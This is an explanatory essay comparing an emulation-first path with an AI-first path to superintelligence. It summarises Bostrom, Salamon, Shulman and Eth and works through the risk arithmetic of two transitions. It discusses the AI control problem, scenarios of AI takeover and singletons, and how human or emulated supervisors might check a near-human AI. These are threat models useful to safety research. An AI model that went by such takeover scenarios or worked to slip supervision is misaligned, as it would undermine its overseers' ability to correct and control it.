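# From a world of brain emulations to superintelligent AI: the second transition

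## What is the second transition, and why expect one?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Nobody has yet done it with a human brain. If engineers succeeded and the cost fell far enough, emulations could come to do most of the world's work. The first transition is the change from a world of biological humans to that world. The second transition, which may follow, is the arrival of a superintelligence in a world that emulations already largely run. The superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and it would not be a copy of any person.

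The idea comes from a debate about safety. Some people who fear that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI have hoped that emulations would come first, because emulations would be recognisably human and could then build AI carefully. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, by Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, was an early examination of that hope. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of a human mind. Salamon gave the paper as a talk in August 2011 at the AGI-11 conference in Mountain View, California, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she and Shulman worked at the time, released the transcript in January 2014. Later that year the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) discussed the second transition under that name in *Superintelligence*. In 2026 AI that copies no one's brain is far ahead of brain emulation,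 so the question of which ought to come first is about strategy rather than forecasting.

### From a brain to a program

Emulating a brain means scanning it, turning the scan into a model and running the model on a computer. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes one method, which destroys the original brain. Technicians freeze the brain or vitrify it (turn it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then extracts a three-dimensional map of the connections between the neurons. Programmers combine this map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a sufficiently large computer.

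Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) defines emulation more strictly than simulation. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I, and changes by a fixed rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). An observer sees only an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates this one if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs from nearly the same starting point, whatever goes on inside it. To emulate it, the other system must also follow the same internal rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. A chatbot that had learned to write exactly like a particular person would be at best a simulation of that person, because it could produce the same writing by a different internal rule.

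Taken literally, that standard is too high for a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny errors in the starting state growing until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test: the errors in the model should be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might also have done. Meeting this test matters because the hope for safety depends on the person's motives surviving the process intact. Bostrom expects that cruder versions would work earlier and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

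Brain emulation looks feasible to its proponents because it needs rather little theory. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, engineers need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. They could therefore build a working emulation without knowing why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is or how the brain produces intelligence.

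De novo AI is AI that its makers design or train as a new system. Today's language models are an example, because they learn from what people have written and aren't modeled on anyone's brain. Neuromorphic AI falls between de novo AI and emulation. It uses some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any particular person. Bostrom lists a few principles that neuroscience has already provided (the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it handles perception in a hierarchy) and supposes that a few more might be enough for someone to piece together a working mind. The categories have no sharp boundaries. Neurons inspired the first artificial neural networks, but language models count here as de novo AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) places a model of a generic human brain, as opposed to a specific person's, somewhere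 between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

Both Bostrom and Eth regard the neuromorphic kind as probably the most dangerous of these. A good emulation would keep whatever compassion the original person had. Neuromorphic AI would have no human motives by default, and its makers might have got it working by imitating the brain without understanding it. De novo AI would lack human motives too, but its designers are more likely to have to understand it, because they build it from scratch. The ranking describes what is likely on average, and Bostrom grants that some de novo designs would be worse than some neuromorphic ones.

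### Copies, speed and saved states

An emulation would be a person in many respects, but also a file. Almost every argument about emulations and AI depends on what one can do with a file.

Raising and training a good engineer takes decades, but an emulated engineer can be copied as quickly as any other software of the same size. If software was the last obstacle to emulation, and many computers had already been built by the time it was overcome, Salamon and Shulman think the population of digital minds could quickly reach the billions. Emulations descended from one person form a copy clan. Its members share every memory up to the moment of copying and diverge afterwards, so an employer could have one learn accounting and another electrical engineering. Bostrom observes that this would give a clan varied skills but not varied talents. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution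 of Superorganisms* that competition would favour clans whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

Unlike a biological brain, an emulation can also run at different speeds, up to the limit of its hardware. The speed-up factor is the number of years an emulation experiences in one calendar year, and its subjective time is calendar time multiplied by that factor. Eth reports that the economist Robin Hanson has estimated that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological humans, and sometimes a million times faster or more. An emulation would experience about two years and nine months in one calendar day at a factor of 1,000, and about eleven and a half days in one second at a factor of a million. These estimates are guesses about hardware that does not exist, but the argument depends only on the factor being large.

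An emulation can also be saved and restarted. In the talk, Salamon gives the example of saving yourself at a moment of peak productivity and going back to that version when you begin to flag. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Shulman imagines a government that carefully vets one loyal emulation, stores it, and copies the stored state billions of times to fill its army, police and bureaucracy. Each copy works for only a short time before a fresh one replaces it, so that value drift, the gradual change in what a mind cares about, doesn't erode its loyalty. Shulman points out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but also a permanent tyranny. Backups would change war too. Bostrom notes that threatening to kill nine-tenths of an enemy's population deters very little if the enemy can restore the dead from storage.

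Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes the kind of world that could result, and Eth summarises the parts that bear on AI. In that world, renting an emulation is cheaper than paying a human for the same work. Employers copy the most profitable workers, train the copies in whatever way is most profitable, and keep the small alterations to their minds that increase profit. The number of emulations climbs fast, and before long they do almost all the labour that biological humans used to do. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smarter, more patient, more absorbed in its work and less prone to mistakes than most people today. He sees weaker evidence that emulations would also be more law-abiding and better coordinated. Their economy would be much more competitive than ours. They would also do scientific research, including research on AI unless something prevented it.

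### Why emulation would not be the last step

Salamon and Shulman say that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state". Their main reason is that if human researchers can design de novo AI, then emulations of those researchers can too, and sooner, because there can be more of them and they can think faster. An emulation world therefore eventually either develops AI or puts a lasting end to the research.

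The premise about human researchers was more open to doubt in 2011 than it is now. The step from ability to action is weaker. Emulations that could build AI quickly might not want to, and one that had thought about the matter for several subjective centuries might be warier of it than we are. But even if most emulations declined to build AI, their world would not yet be stable, because every clan, company and government with enough hardware would have to keep declining, and a single successful project would end it. The alternative to AI therefore has to be something as strong as a permanent halt. The argument is compatible with an emulation era of a few months or of many years, and Hanson's picture assumes that AI arrives late enough for an emulation economy to settle down first.

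The talk mentions other forces that would keep an emulation world changing. Emulations could try out variations on the brain, as evolution did, or on education, and copy whatever worked across all their hardware at once. A single clan might gain control by economic means or by hacking. Long competition could erode the values that made emulations seem safe. None of these leads directly to de novo AI, but each makes it harder to imagine the emulation world staying as it is. Salamon concedes that a brain looks like "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for code so tangled that nobody can safely change it one piece at a time. That would slow emulations' efforts to improve themselves, but it would also give an ambitious emulation a good reason to start afresh with a cleaner design.

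Bostrom reaches the same conclusion by comparing the power of the two technologies. If AI comes first, people might still make emulations, perhaps to preserve particular human minds, but mature AI would already have made emulation obsolete for every other purpose. If emulation comes first, AI is still possible and still the stronger technology, so another upheaval lies ahead, with its own danger on top of the danger already survived. This asymmetry is central to his case against assuming that it is safer for emulation to come first.

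In an earlier chapter of the book he uses "second transition" more broadly, for any later technological jump big and steep enough to let one power permanently overtake all the rest. Nanotechnology might cause one, but his main example is self-improving AI built by emulations. He measures the jump's steepness against the general speed of events. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A takeoff of one calendar month would seem abrupt to a biological human, but to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed it would last more than eighty years. So the faster life is after the first transition, the less steep the second will tend to be for those living through it.

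Eth points out that Bostrom's asymmetry presupposes a higher ceiling for de novo AI, which, unlike emulation, does not have to work within the architecture of the human brain. Eth finds this assumption reasonable, since the upper limit is "presumably higher" for de novo AI and the path of improvement is likely to be steeper. Bostrom adds that AI can use computing power more efficiently than an emulation, and that it might combine all the available hardware into one integrated intellect, whereas emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers. His better-known point that machines can far outstrip any biological cortex does not favor AI over emulations, since emulations also run on machines. These arguments are plausible, but none of them is based on measurement.

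If the presupposition is wrong, emulations could go on improving themselves until they matched anything a designer could build. They would have to do it by editing the brain, and Salamon warns that once the editing starts, "the brains can become inhuman fast". A heavily edited emulation might be hardly easier to trust than a mind designed from scratch, in which case the emulation world would still have to deal with alien and very powerful minds. But if emulations and de novo AI had similar capability ceilings, de novo AI would arrive among near-equals, which is a good deal less frightening than what Bostrom has in mind.

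If a second transition is likely, then the case for emulation depends on whether a world that has been through emulation would be better prepared for AI than a world of biological humans. The people who first took an interest leaned towards thinking it would be. Salamon's abstract for her talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI, though a poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence. In the talk she says that humanity's chances are "probably better" with emulation, and that she is least sure whether anyone could make it come first. Eth agrees that the chances are probably better. He thinks the shift to emulation is less dangerous than the later shift to AI, and matters mainly because of how it would affect that later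 shift. Bostrom accepts that emulations would probably make the arrival of AI less risky, but still finds it "very unclear" whether going through both transitions would be safer overall.

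## How do the risks of two transitions add up?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humanity faces one dangerous transition if AI comes first and two if emulations come first. For the emulation-first path, he adds the existential risk of the first transition to the existential risk of the second, given that the world has survived the first. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

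The AI-first path has only one dangerous step, even though people might still build emulations after AI. If the superintelligence had turned out badly, the catastrophe would already have happened. If it had turned out well, a very capable and well-aligned system (one that pursues the goals humanity intends) would be there to manage the arrival of emulations. Bostrom makes the same argument about nanotechnology. Superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the danger from superintelligence, so if both are coming it is better to develop superintelligence first. He adds in a note that the opposite order could sometimes be right, because an easier challenge might force humanity to build better institutions before the harder one arrives. The hope is that emulations would help in this way if they came first.

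Counting AI-first as one step is a slight simplification. Bostrom expects superintelligence to end wars and technology races if it forms a singleton, a single decision-making body able to prevent any challenge to its rule. If several rival powers had superintelligence, later technologies could still be dangerous, and an estimate of the AI-first risk would have to include those dangers.

### The break-even condition

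Bostrom puts no numbers on the sum, but it is easy to write down. Let D be the probability of existential catastrophe if biological humans meet superintelligent AI first. Let E be the probability that the emulation transition ends in catastrophe, and S the probability that the second transition does, given that the world survived the first. Finally, let q be the probability that the second transition never happens, perhaps because emulations ban AI for good or see no need for it. The world survives the emulation transition with probability 1 − E and then faces a further risk of (1 − q)S. The total risk on the emulation-first path is therefore

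E + (1 − E)(1 − q)S

Emulation-first is safer if this is less than D, which is the same as saying that

(1 − q)S < (D − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 30%, E is 10% and q is zero. The right-hand side is then 0.20 divided by 0.90, or 22.2%. The extra transition would be worth it only if emulations cut the risk from AI's arrival from 30% to below 22.2%, a reduction of about a quarter. If they handled AI exactly as well as biological humans would, the total risk would be 37%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

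When q is zero, the required cut equals the odds of E divided by the odds of D, where the odds of a probability are the probability divided by one minus itself. In the example the odds are 1/9 and 3/7, which gives 26%. For someone who puts biological humans' chance of catastrophe at 60%, emulations need to cut that chance by only 7%. At 15% they need to cut it by 63%, and at 10% even perfect emulations would only break even. This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's view that emulation-first should attract only those who are "quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage an AI transition".

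A chance q that the second transition never happens has the same effect as a lower S. If q is 20%, S can be as high as 27.8%. But q should cover only worlds that do without AI and are still worth living in. If a permanent tyranny stops the research, the emulation transition has failed, and that outcome belongs in E.

### How dangerous is the first step?

Eth would judge emulation mainly by its effect on the second transition, and he gives several reasons to think E is low. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so an emulation with minor errors might still be sane. Psychologists and psychiatrists know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in human minds, while nobody has comparable experience with de novo AI. A dangerous emulation would also start with only human ability, and none of the world's seven billion people had managed to take over with that. Because the brain is so messy,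 Eth expects an emulation to improve itself slowly enough for people to stop it.

Bostrom considers similar advantages but is less convinced by them. He agrees that an emulation's abilities would probably be easier to understand than those of an unfamiliar AI. But understanding a person's abilities doesn't tell us how that person will respond to enhancement, and careful engineers might design an AI to be understandable both before and after changes. Copying someone's motives might require a very accurate emulation. Even then, the most virtuous volunteer might behave differently with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world. Bostrom also sees no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff with emulations, though he allows that they might use existing hardware less efficiently. *Superintelligence 27*, notes that Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group on the book, suggests that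 the takeoff might even be more abrupt with emulation than with AI.

Eth's comparison with seven billion humans is his weakest point, because none of those people could make a billion copies of themselves. His point about screening is stronger, at least while a careful group controls the technology and can test each candidate before making copies. It is less reassuring once scanning is cheap and anyone with money can upload whomever they like.

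Even if Eth is right that the second step is much more dangerous than the first, his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. Suppose E is 10% and S is 25%. The second step is then two and a half times as dangerous as the first, yet the total risk is 32.5% for emulation-first and 30% for AI-first. Emulation-first is safer only if the reduction in AI risk, D − S, is greater than the risk emulation adds, E(1 − S). In this example the reduction is 5 percentage points and the addition is 7.5.

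Eth also argues that if a team of highly competent emulations could not make AI safe, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it. That is a good reason to think S is lower than D, but it doesn't show how much lower. His case is strongest if E is very small. If E is 2%, emulations need to cut the AI risk by only about 5%, which almost any real advantage in handling AI would achieve. If E is 20%, they need to cut it by more than half. Much of the disagreement between the two writers could therefore be about how dangerous the emulation transition itself is, and neither has much evidence about that.

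### When a push for emulation produces something else

Promoting emulation doesn't ensure that it arrives first, because the research it needs might make neuromorphic AI possible sooner. The comparison so far has left out this risk. Bostrom uses the term technology coupling for cases like this, in which developing one technology tends to bring another with it. He grants for the sake of argument that emulation is the best outcome, de novo AI the next best and neuromorphic AI the worst. Even then, promoting emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI when leaving things alone would have led to de novo AI.

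Let p be the probability that the push produces neuromorphic AI first, and N the risk if it does. If the push otherwise succeeds, it lowers total risk when

pN + (1 − p)[E + (1 − E)(1 − q)S] < D

If p is 30% and N is 45%, with the other numbers unchanged, the neuromorphic branch contributes 13.5 percentage points of risk. To keep the total below 30%, the emulation branch must contribute less than 16.5 points. That branch has a probability of 70%, so the risk within it must be below 23.6%. After accounting for the 10% risk from the emulation transition, S must be below about 15%, which means emulations would now have to halve the risk that biological humans face. If p were above 57%, the push would do more harm than good even if emulations could make AI perfectly safe.

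*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is pessimistic about this branch. It argues that others could turn partial brain emulations, which capture some of the brain's useful mechanisms but not a whole person, into dangerous AI. Eth accepts this danger too, and would speed up emulation only in ways that make it more likely to come first without making neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. His condition is stricter than the formula, which allows a large gain on one branch to offset some loss on the other, but it has the advantage of not requiring a guess at N.

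A push might also change nothing, because de novo AI arrives first anyway. The risk is then D with or without the push, so these cases reduce the push's effect on total risk without changing which side of the inequality is larger. A push with a 7% chance of producing emulation first and a 3% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first has the same break-even point as one with chances of 70% and 30%, but a tenth of the effect on total risk. So p is best read as the neuromorphic share of the cases in which the push makes a difference.

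Bostrom's list of the conditions that favour promoting emulation fits this sum fairly well. The case for promotion is stronger for someone who is very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem (getting a superintelligence to do what its makers want), which amounts to a high D. It is also stronger for someone who doesn't worry much about neuromorphic AI, the second transition or multipolar outcomes, in which several powers share control of the world. The list also has two conditions about timing, one of which is that emulation and AI are due at about the same time by default, since otherwise a push would rarely change the order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, is discouraging on this point, as it puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and human-level AI well before then.

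Bostrom's remaining condition is that one prefers superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. When he wrote, he was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so speeding up work on it would matter mainly if machine intelligence came rather late. That might suit someone who wants superintelligence soon enough to prevent other disasters but fears it will arrive before the control problem is solved. Bostrom thought the timescales were too uncertain to give this consideration much weight.

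### Which numbers matter most

Each row of the table uses the assumptions of the first example (D = 30%, E = 10%, q = 0 and no neuromorphic branch), except for the changes listed in that row.

| Change | S must be below | Cut needed compared with D |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 22.2% | 26% |
| E = 5% | 26.3% | 12% |
| E = 20% | 12.5% | 58% |
| D = 15% | 5.6% | 63% |
| D = 60% | 55.6% | 7% |
| q = 20% | 27.8% | 7% |
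| 10% chance of neuromorphic AI, at 45% risk | 20.4% | 32% |
| 30% chance of neuromorphic AI, at 45% risk | 15.1% | 50% |
| 50% chance of neuromorphic AI, at 45% risk | 5.6% | 81% |
| 30% chance of neuromorphic AI, at 60% risk | 7.9% | 74% |

D and E have the largest effects per percentage point. Near the starting values, an extra point on D raises the permitted S by 1.1 points, and an extra point on E lowers it by nearly 0.9. An extra point on the chance of neuromorphic AI lowers it by less than 0.2 at first, but each further point lowers it by more, and that chance could plausibly be almost anywhere from negligible to more likely than not. A person could therefore agree with Eth about everything that happens after emulation and still oppose funding the research.

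### The cost of waiting

Bostrom distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk belongs to a particular transition and ends when the transition does. Its size need not depend on how long the transition takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike or of nuclear war among rival states, builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. D, E and S are all step risks, so the formula adds no risk for a path that takes forty years instead of five.

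If the emulation-first path takes longer, the total should include the risk from the extra years. Twenty extra years, each with a 0.5% chance of an unrelated existential catastrophe, would add about 9.5% risk, nearly as much as the emulation transition itself, and would lower the permitted S from 22.2% to 14%. At 0.1% a year, the permitted S would fall only to a little under 21%. Bostrom leans towards a lower figure like this. He thinks an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it was, and that the extra time could be valuable for work on the control problem.

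But biological humans could use that time too. If the world can delay AI long enough for emulation to arrive, the fair comparison is with an equally long delay spent preparing without emulations. Suppose the delay alone would lower D from 30% to 25%. The permitted S would then drop to 16.7%, because some of the benefit that people credit to emulation would have come from the delay.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections *Superintelligence 27* summarises, thinks Bostrom may have underestimated the state risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. At least one step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must therefore be one that almost nothing gets past, and people call this step the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of us, it is probably not superintelligent AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space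 would be as visible as they would have been. So we may face other dangers before AI, including ones nobody has thought of.

Amodei argues that waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom supposes and that AI is less dangerous, and both points count against developing emulations first. But his argument depends on the hard step lying in our future, and the case for that rests on a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence. If the hard step was the origin of life, the empty sky is not evidence about the risks of the next century. One reader in the group also objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising anything. The argument is a reason to be less sure that state risk is low, but it gives no annual rate to use in the sum.

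Waiting may also depend on an agreement not to build AI, and that agreement might fail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* models a moratorium that has the same chance of collapsing every month while engineers take twelve months to build an emulation. Finishing slightly sooner matters most if the moratorium would last about twelve months on average. A much more durable one would hold until the emulation was ready anyway, and a much weaker one would collapse long before then. Even in the most favourable case, finishing 0.3 months sooner adds less than one percentage point to the chance that the emulation is ready before the moratorium collapses. The memo is about emulations built after human-level AI, so its numbers don't apply to Bostrom's emulation-first path, but an agreement could fail on that path too.

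Once emulations exist, calendar time may be a poor measure of state risk. The chance of an asteroid strike would still depend on calendar time, but emulations thinking a thousand times faster than humans could go from a quarrel to a war in an afternoon. So an emulation era could be dangerous even if it lasted only two years.

How bad a delay would be also depends on whose interests count. The formula is about humanity's whole future, and from that standpoint Bostrom thinks a delay can be well worth having. He contrasts this with a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century by default, so that view gives a much stronger case for rushing towards emulation or any other technology that might save them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once people have a reasonable chance of very long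 lives by some other route, the same view gives them a strong reason to avoid existential risk.

### Linked risks and partial losses

The two transitions might go well or badly for the same reasons. Suppose our civilisation is equally likely to be careful or careless, and nobody knows which. The chance of catastrophe from emulation is 2% if it is careful and 18% if it is careless, and the chance from AI is 10% or 50%. The average risks are 10% and 30%, as in the first example. Emulations are assumed to be no better than humans at handling AI. Careful civilisations are more likely to survive the first transition, so the average risk of the second for those that survive is 28.2% rather than 30%. The total risk is 35.4%, compared with 37% if the transitions were unrelated.

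So the link makes two transitions less dangerous than they look when we treat them as independent, but in this example emulation-first is still riskier. The link could also mislead survivors into thinking that the emulation transition had made them better at handling AI, when they had been careful all along. And a world could survive the first transition in bad shape, with rival groups of emulations already in an arms race. S would then be higher than estimated beforehand.

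The formula also counts every outcome as either a catastrophe or a success. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers some outcomes short of extinction. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, quotes his condition that such an event would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A world tyranny that nobody could overthrow would qualify. But *Endgame Philosophy* notes that disasters humanity could endure belong to a lesser category, even if they cause immense suffering. If emulations drove most biological humans into poverty for two generations and the world then recovered, the formula would count the transition as a complete success.

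The calculation also leaves out permanent but partial losses. To include them, we can compare how much of the future's value each path would keep on average. Suppose one in five emulation transitions that avoid catastrophe still leaves a lasting flaw that removes a fifth of that value. The average loss across all emulation transitions that avoid catastrophe is then 4%, and the permitted S falls from 22.2% to 19%.

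This kind of correction can also favour emulation. Bostrom grants that emulations would at least be more likely to have human-like motives than an AI that valued only paperclips, though he thinks how reassuring that is depends on one's view of human nature. If emulations seized power but preserved half of the future's value, that failure would be less bad than a failed AI transition. If every failure in E were of this kind, and the new rulers faced the same second transition as anyone else, the permitted S would rise to 26.3%.

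## Would emulations be better at making AI safe?

For emulation-first to be the safer order, emulations must face a lower risk from AI than biological humans would. Their speed might help, but they might also simply do better work. Leave speed aside for now and imagine them thinking at an ordinary human pace. Eth argues that they would still be the better team, and his argument has three steps:

1. The people whom society chooses to scan will be unusually able and ethical.
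2. Emulations in general will be more careful, rational and patient than most people are today.
3. If a team like that cannot build safe AI, biological humans are even less likely to manage it.

The conclusion that emulations would be better at making AI safe assumes that the right people are copied, that the copies keep their good judgement, and that nobody else builds an AI before they finish their work.

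### Who would be copied?

Eth reasons that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than would want to upload someone much less ethical, especially with so much at stake. He expects the public to debate whom to upload while the technology is new, so early emulations should on average be more ethical than the general population. But he acknowledges that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves.

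But the public can choose only among people willing to be scanned. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, and the copy might not work. Anyone who accepts that gamble has an unusual tolerance for risk, which is a bad trait in someone who will later decide whether an AI is safe enough to switch on. If the scan succeeds, the volunteer will also have learned from experience that an enormous gamble can pay off.

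Readers argued about who would volunteer to be uploaded in the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue between the researcher davidad, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, Anders Sandberg and the organiser, jacobjacob. Davidad had proposed a way to upload humans before 2040. One commenter expected volunteers to be "deeply atypical" and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that some astronauts and mountaineers are sane people who care about something more than their own survival, and that people with terminal cancer would have little to lose. The first commenter answered that the project would need people who could contribute to the research, and that few of them would be willing to die for it. Using the preserved brains of people who had already died would avoid asking anyone to take the risk, but people who arrange to have their brains preserved aren't a random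 sample either.

Salamon and Shulman describe a better safeguard, which is to test the emulation after the scan. Examiners could restart the same saved person in a thousand staged situations, and no copy would remember the others. The organisers could then put well-tested copies into narrow, carefully designed roles, so that the group as a whole was predictable even if its individual members were not. Salamon and Shulman accept that moral objections might prevent all this. We would also learn most from the tests about situations that are short and easy to stage, since finding out how someone behaves after ten years in charge of the world's most important project takes ten years of that person's subjective time.

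Eth admits that market forces would probably overwhelm any early preference for ethical people once employers did most of the copying. Employers would still want skill and reliability, but they would have less use for a worker prepared to say that the company's most valuable project should stop. The self-sacrificing clans in Shulman's paper raise a similar doubt, since someone may be devoted to a clan and care little about everyone else.

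### Would the copies keep their judgement?

Choosing a wise person to emulate helps little if the copying process damages that wisdom. The brain's resilience to small disturbances, which reassures Eth, depends on the kind of disturbance. People who lose a large amount of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak, but quite small chemical changes can alter how a person feels and learns. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, impair memory formation. Even a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style.

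An emulation needs rules for learning as well as rules for thinking. Neuroscientists have a fairly good account of how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know much less about how experience changes the connections between neurons over hours and weeks, a process that depends on hormones, sleep, gene expression and the making of new proteins. These changes are hard to study because the methods that show individual synapses in fine detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to look at the same synapse twice.

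An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might recognise its family and pass every test on its first day. But over the following months, it could draw different lessons from its experience than the original person would have. It might become a little more impulsive, or a little less willing to give up a favourite theory, much as someone might after a long course of a drug. If the scan destroyed the brain, testers would struggle to notice, because there would be no original who had lived through the same months to compare it with. They could compare the emulation with the normal range of human behaviour, but a cautious person who became moderately reckless would still be well within that range.

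One participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan describes the worry as whether emulations would be human-like or only "humanish", meaning that they look and behave like human minds but work differently inside. The participant is fairly optimistic, because copying the brain's structure makes human-like minds more likely and researchers could test whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as they would in living tissue. Such tests are a good check on quick responses, but they are much harder to apply to a change of outlook that takes a year.

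The first emulations might not be able to learn. davidad has said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The dialogue compares such an upload to H.M., a patient who lost the ability to form new memories. Commenters discussed what such a mind would be good for. An emulation of a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned just before the exam, might do well in it, since most of the learning had happened in the months before. An emulation of the physicist Edward Witten would know a lot of string theory, but if it couldn't build new knowledge on top of new knowledge, it couldn't write the papers that the real Witten writes. Alignment research is more like Witten's work than like an exam, because nobody yet knows what the researcher ought to have studied.

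davidad thinks an emulation that cannot learn might be enough if factored cognition works. This is the idea that people can break hard intellectual work into small pieces, each short enough for a worker to finish without long-term learning. He is very unsure whether it does. He also says that even an upload with working memory wouldn't, in his view, save the world, which is part of the reason he no longer pursues uploading.

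Perfect emulations would face a milder version of the same trouble. Restarting a trusted worker from a saved state prevents value drift, but it also erases everything the worker has learned since. Leaving notes for the next copy would probably be enough for routine jobs, but a researcher who has spent three years developing a feel for a confusing problem can't write most of it down.

### Careful workers

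Eth bases his second step on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which the typical emulation is smarter, more patient, more rational and more mindful than most people today. Hanson also sees weak evidence that emulations would be more trustworthy and would put more effort into preparing for big disasters. Eth infers that they would make fewer mistakes in alignment and might be better at cooperating to prevent an unsafe AI.

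These traits would help, but most would help with any difficult technical work, including making AI more powerful. Better engineers would produce both better safety research and better AI, and the better AI might come first. The traits would reduce the risk only if they helped safety more than capability. There is some reason to think they would. Building a powerful system can be a matter of trying things until one works, but making it safe may require getting something right before the first real test, and patience and a low error rate matter more there.

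Intelligence by itself is less reassuring, because plenty of clever people are good at defending conclusions they reached for bad reasons, and people who can solve a problem do not always ask whether it is the right one. If selection and training made emulations more capable but not more reflective, they might have better tools when they reached the dangerous stage of AI research but still be no better at judging when to stop.

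The traits Hanson describes also belong to a mature emulation economy, and AI might arrive before one exists. Eth expects that many emulations would soon be much more competent than most humans anyway, at least in matters relevant to AI safety. At first, however, an emulation would just be the person who was scanned, so the comparison is between a group of good researchers and the same researchers running as software.

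Salamon and Shulman suggest some reasons why emulations might be more prudent even without selection. Someone who could live indefinitely has more to lose and may take the long view. An emulation would also have lived through radical technological change, so it might take talk of another upheaval more seriously. Both factors seem likely to make emulations more careful, though people who have lived through one revolution aren't always more careful about the next.

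Emulations might also be better than biological humans at teaching AI human values. Specifying a value such as fairness in a form a machine can use is extremely hard, so some proposals have AI learn values by watching people and getting their feedback. Eth notes that emulations could supply more of that feedback than biological humans could. He also mentions a scheme for connecting AI directly to a human nervous system, so that the AI carries out the human's wishes. This would be easier with a virtual brain than with a biological one.

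More feedback is useful only if the emulations giving it know what to approve. A million copies of one person could rate a million answers, but their ratings would reflect roughly one person's opinion of fairness. Eth proposes drawing the emulations from many cultures. He thinks such a group, if well coordinated, would begin to embody "coherent extrapolated volition", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of MIRI. It means what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The idea is attractive, but it would require the group to become wiser together without splitting into factions or persuading itself of something strange.

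### One good team among many

Eth's third step compares a team of humans with a team of emulations working on the same problem. If the emulations have every ability the humans have and some extra ones, they ought to do at least as well. Their advantage is smaller if copying has impaired their judgement or if the team consists mostly of copies of a few people. Ten thousand copies of one brilliant researcher can read each other's proofs, but they all had the same education and are likely to overlook the same things.

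Even an excellent safety team doesn't control what other teams do. To use invented numbers, suppose that twenty groups are able to build superintelligence, and that each has a 5% chance of recklessly building an unsafe one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one group does so is about 64%. If emulations are so much more careful that each group's chance is only 2%, the probability falls to 33%. But if their technical skill also doubles the number of groups able to build superintelligence, it rises again to 55%. So it isn't enough for the average emulation to be more ethical than the average person, because the least careful group with enough hardware may decide the outcome.

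The good team could still help everyone if its methods were public and added little delay or loss of performance. A reckless company has little reason to refuse a safe design that works as well as its own. If the safe design takes a year longer or halves the system's performance, the company has to weigh safety against that loss. One commenter on davidad's plan thought success was no more plausible than sped-up researchers producing nothing useful, or producing something useful that people ignored.

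### Minds closer to the machine

Bostrom also argues, as summarized in *Superintelligence 27*, that emulations smarter than humans would bring to the second transition some of the same benefits as improving human brains. This argument doesn't depend on good character. He makes the related point that an AI is easier to control when the controller is closer to it in ability. A supervisor who can nearly do the AI's work can follow its reasoning, notice missing steps and tell a poor excuse from a good one.

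Emulations' greater ability would help most while the AI is near human level. Suppose the best human researchers score 100 on some scale of ability, emulations score 120, and a supervisor can reliably check work up to 30 points above its own level. Humans could then supervise an AI up to 130, and emulations up to 150. If the AI stayed at 140 for a while, only emulations could reliably check its work, which could determine whether it is made safe. If it went quickly from 100 to 1,000, emulations would lose the ability to supervise it only slightly later than humans.

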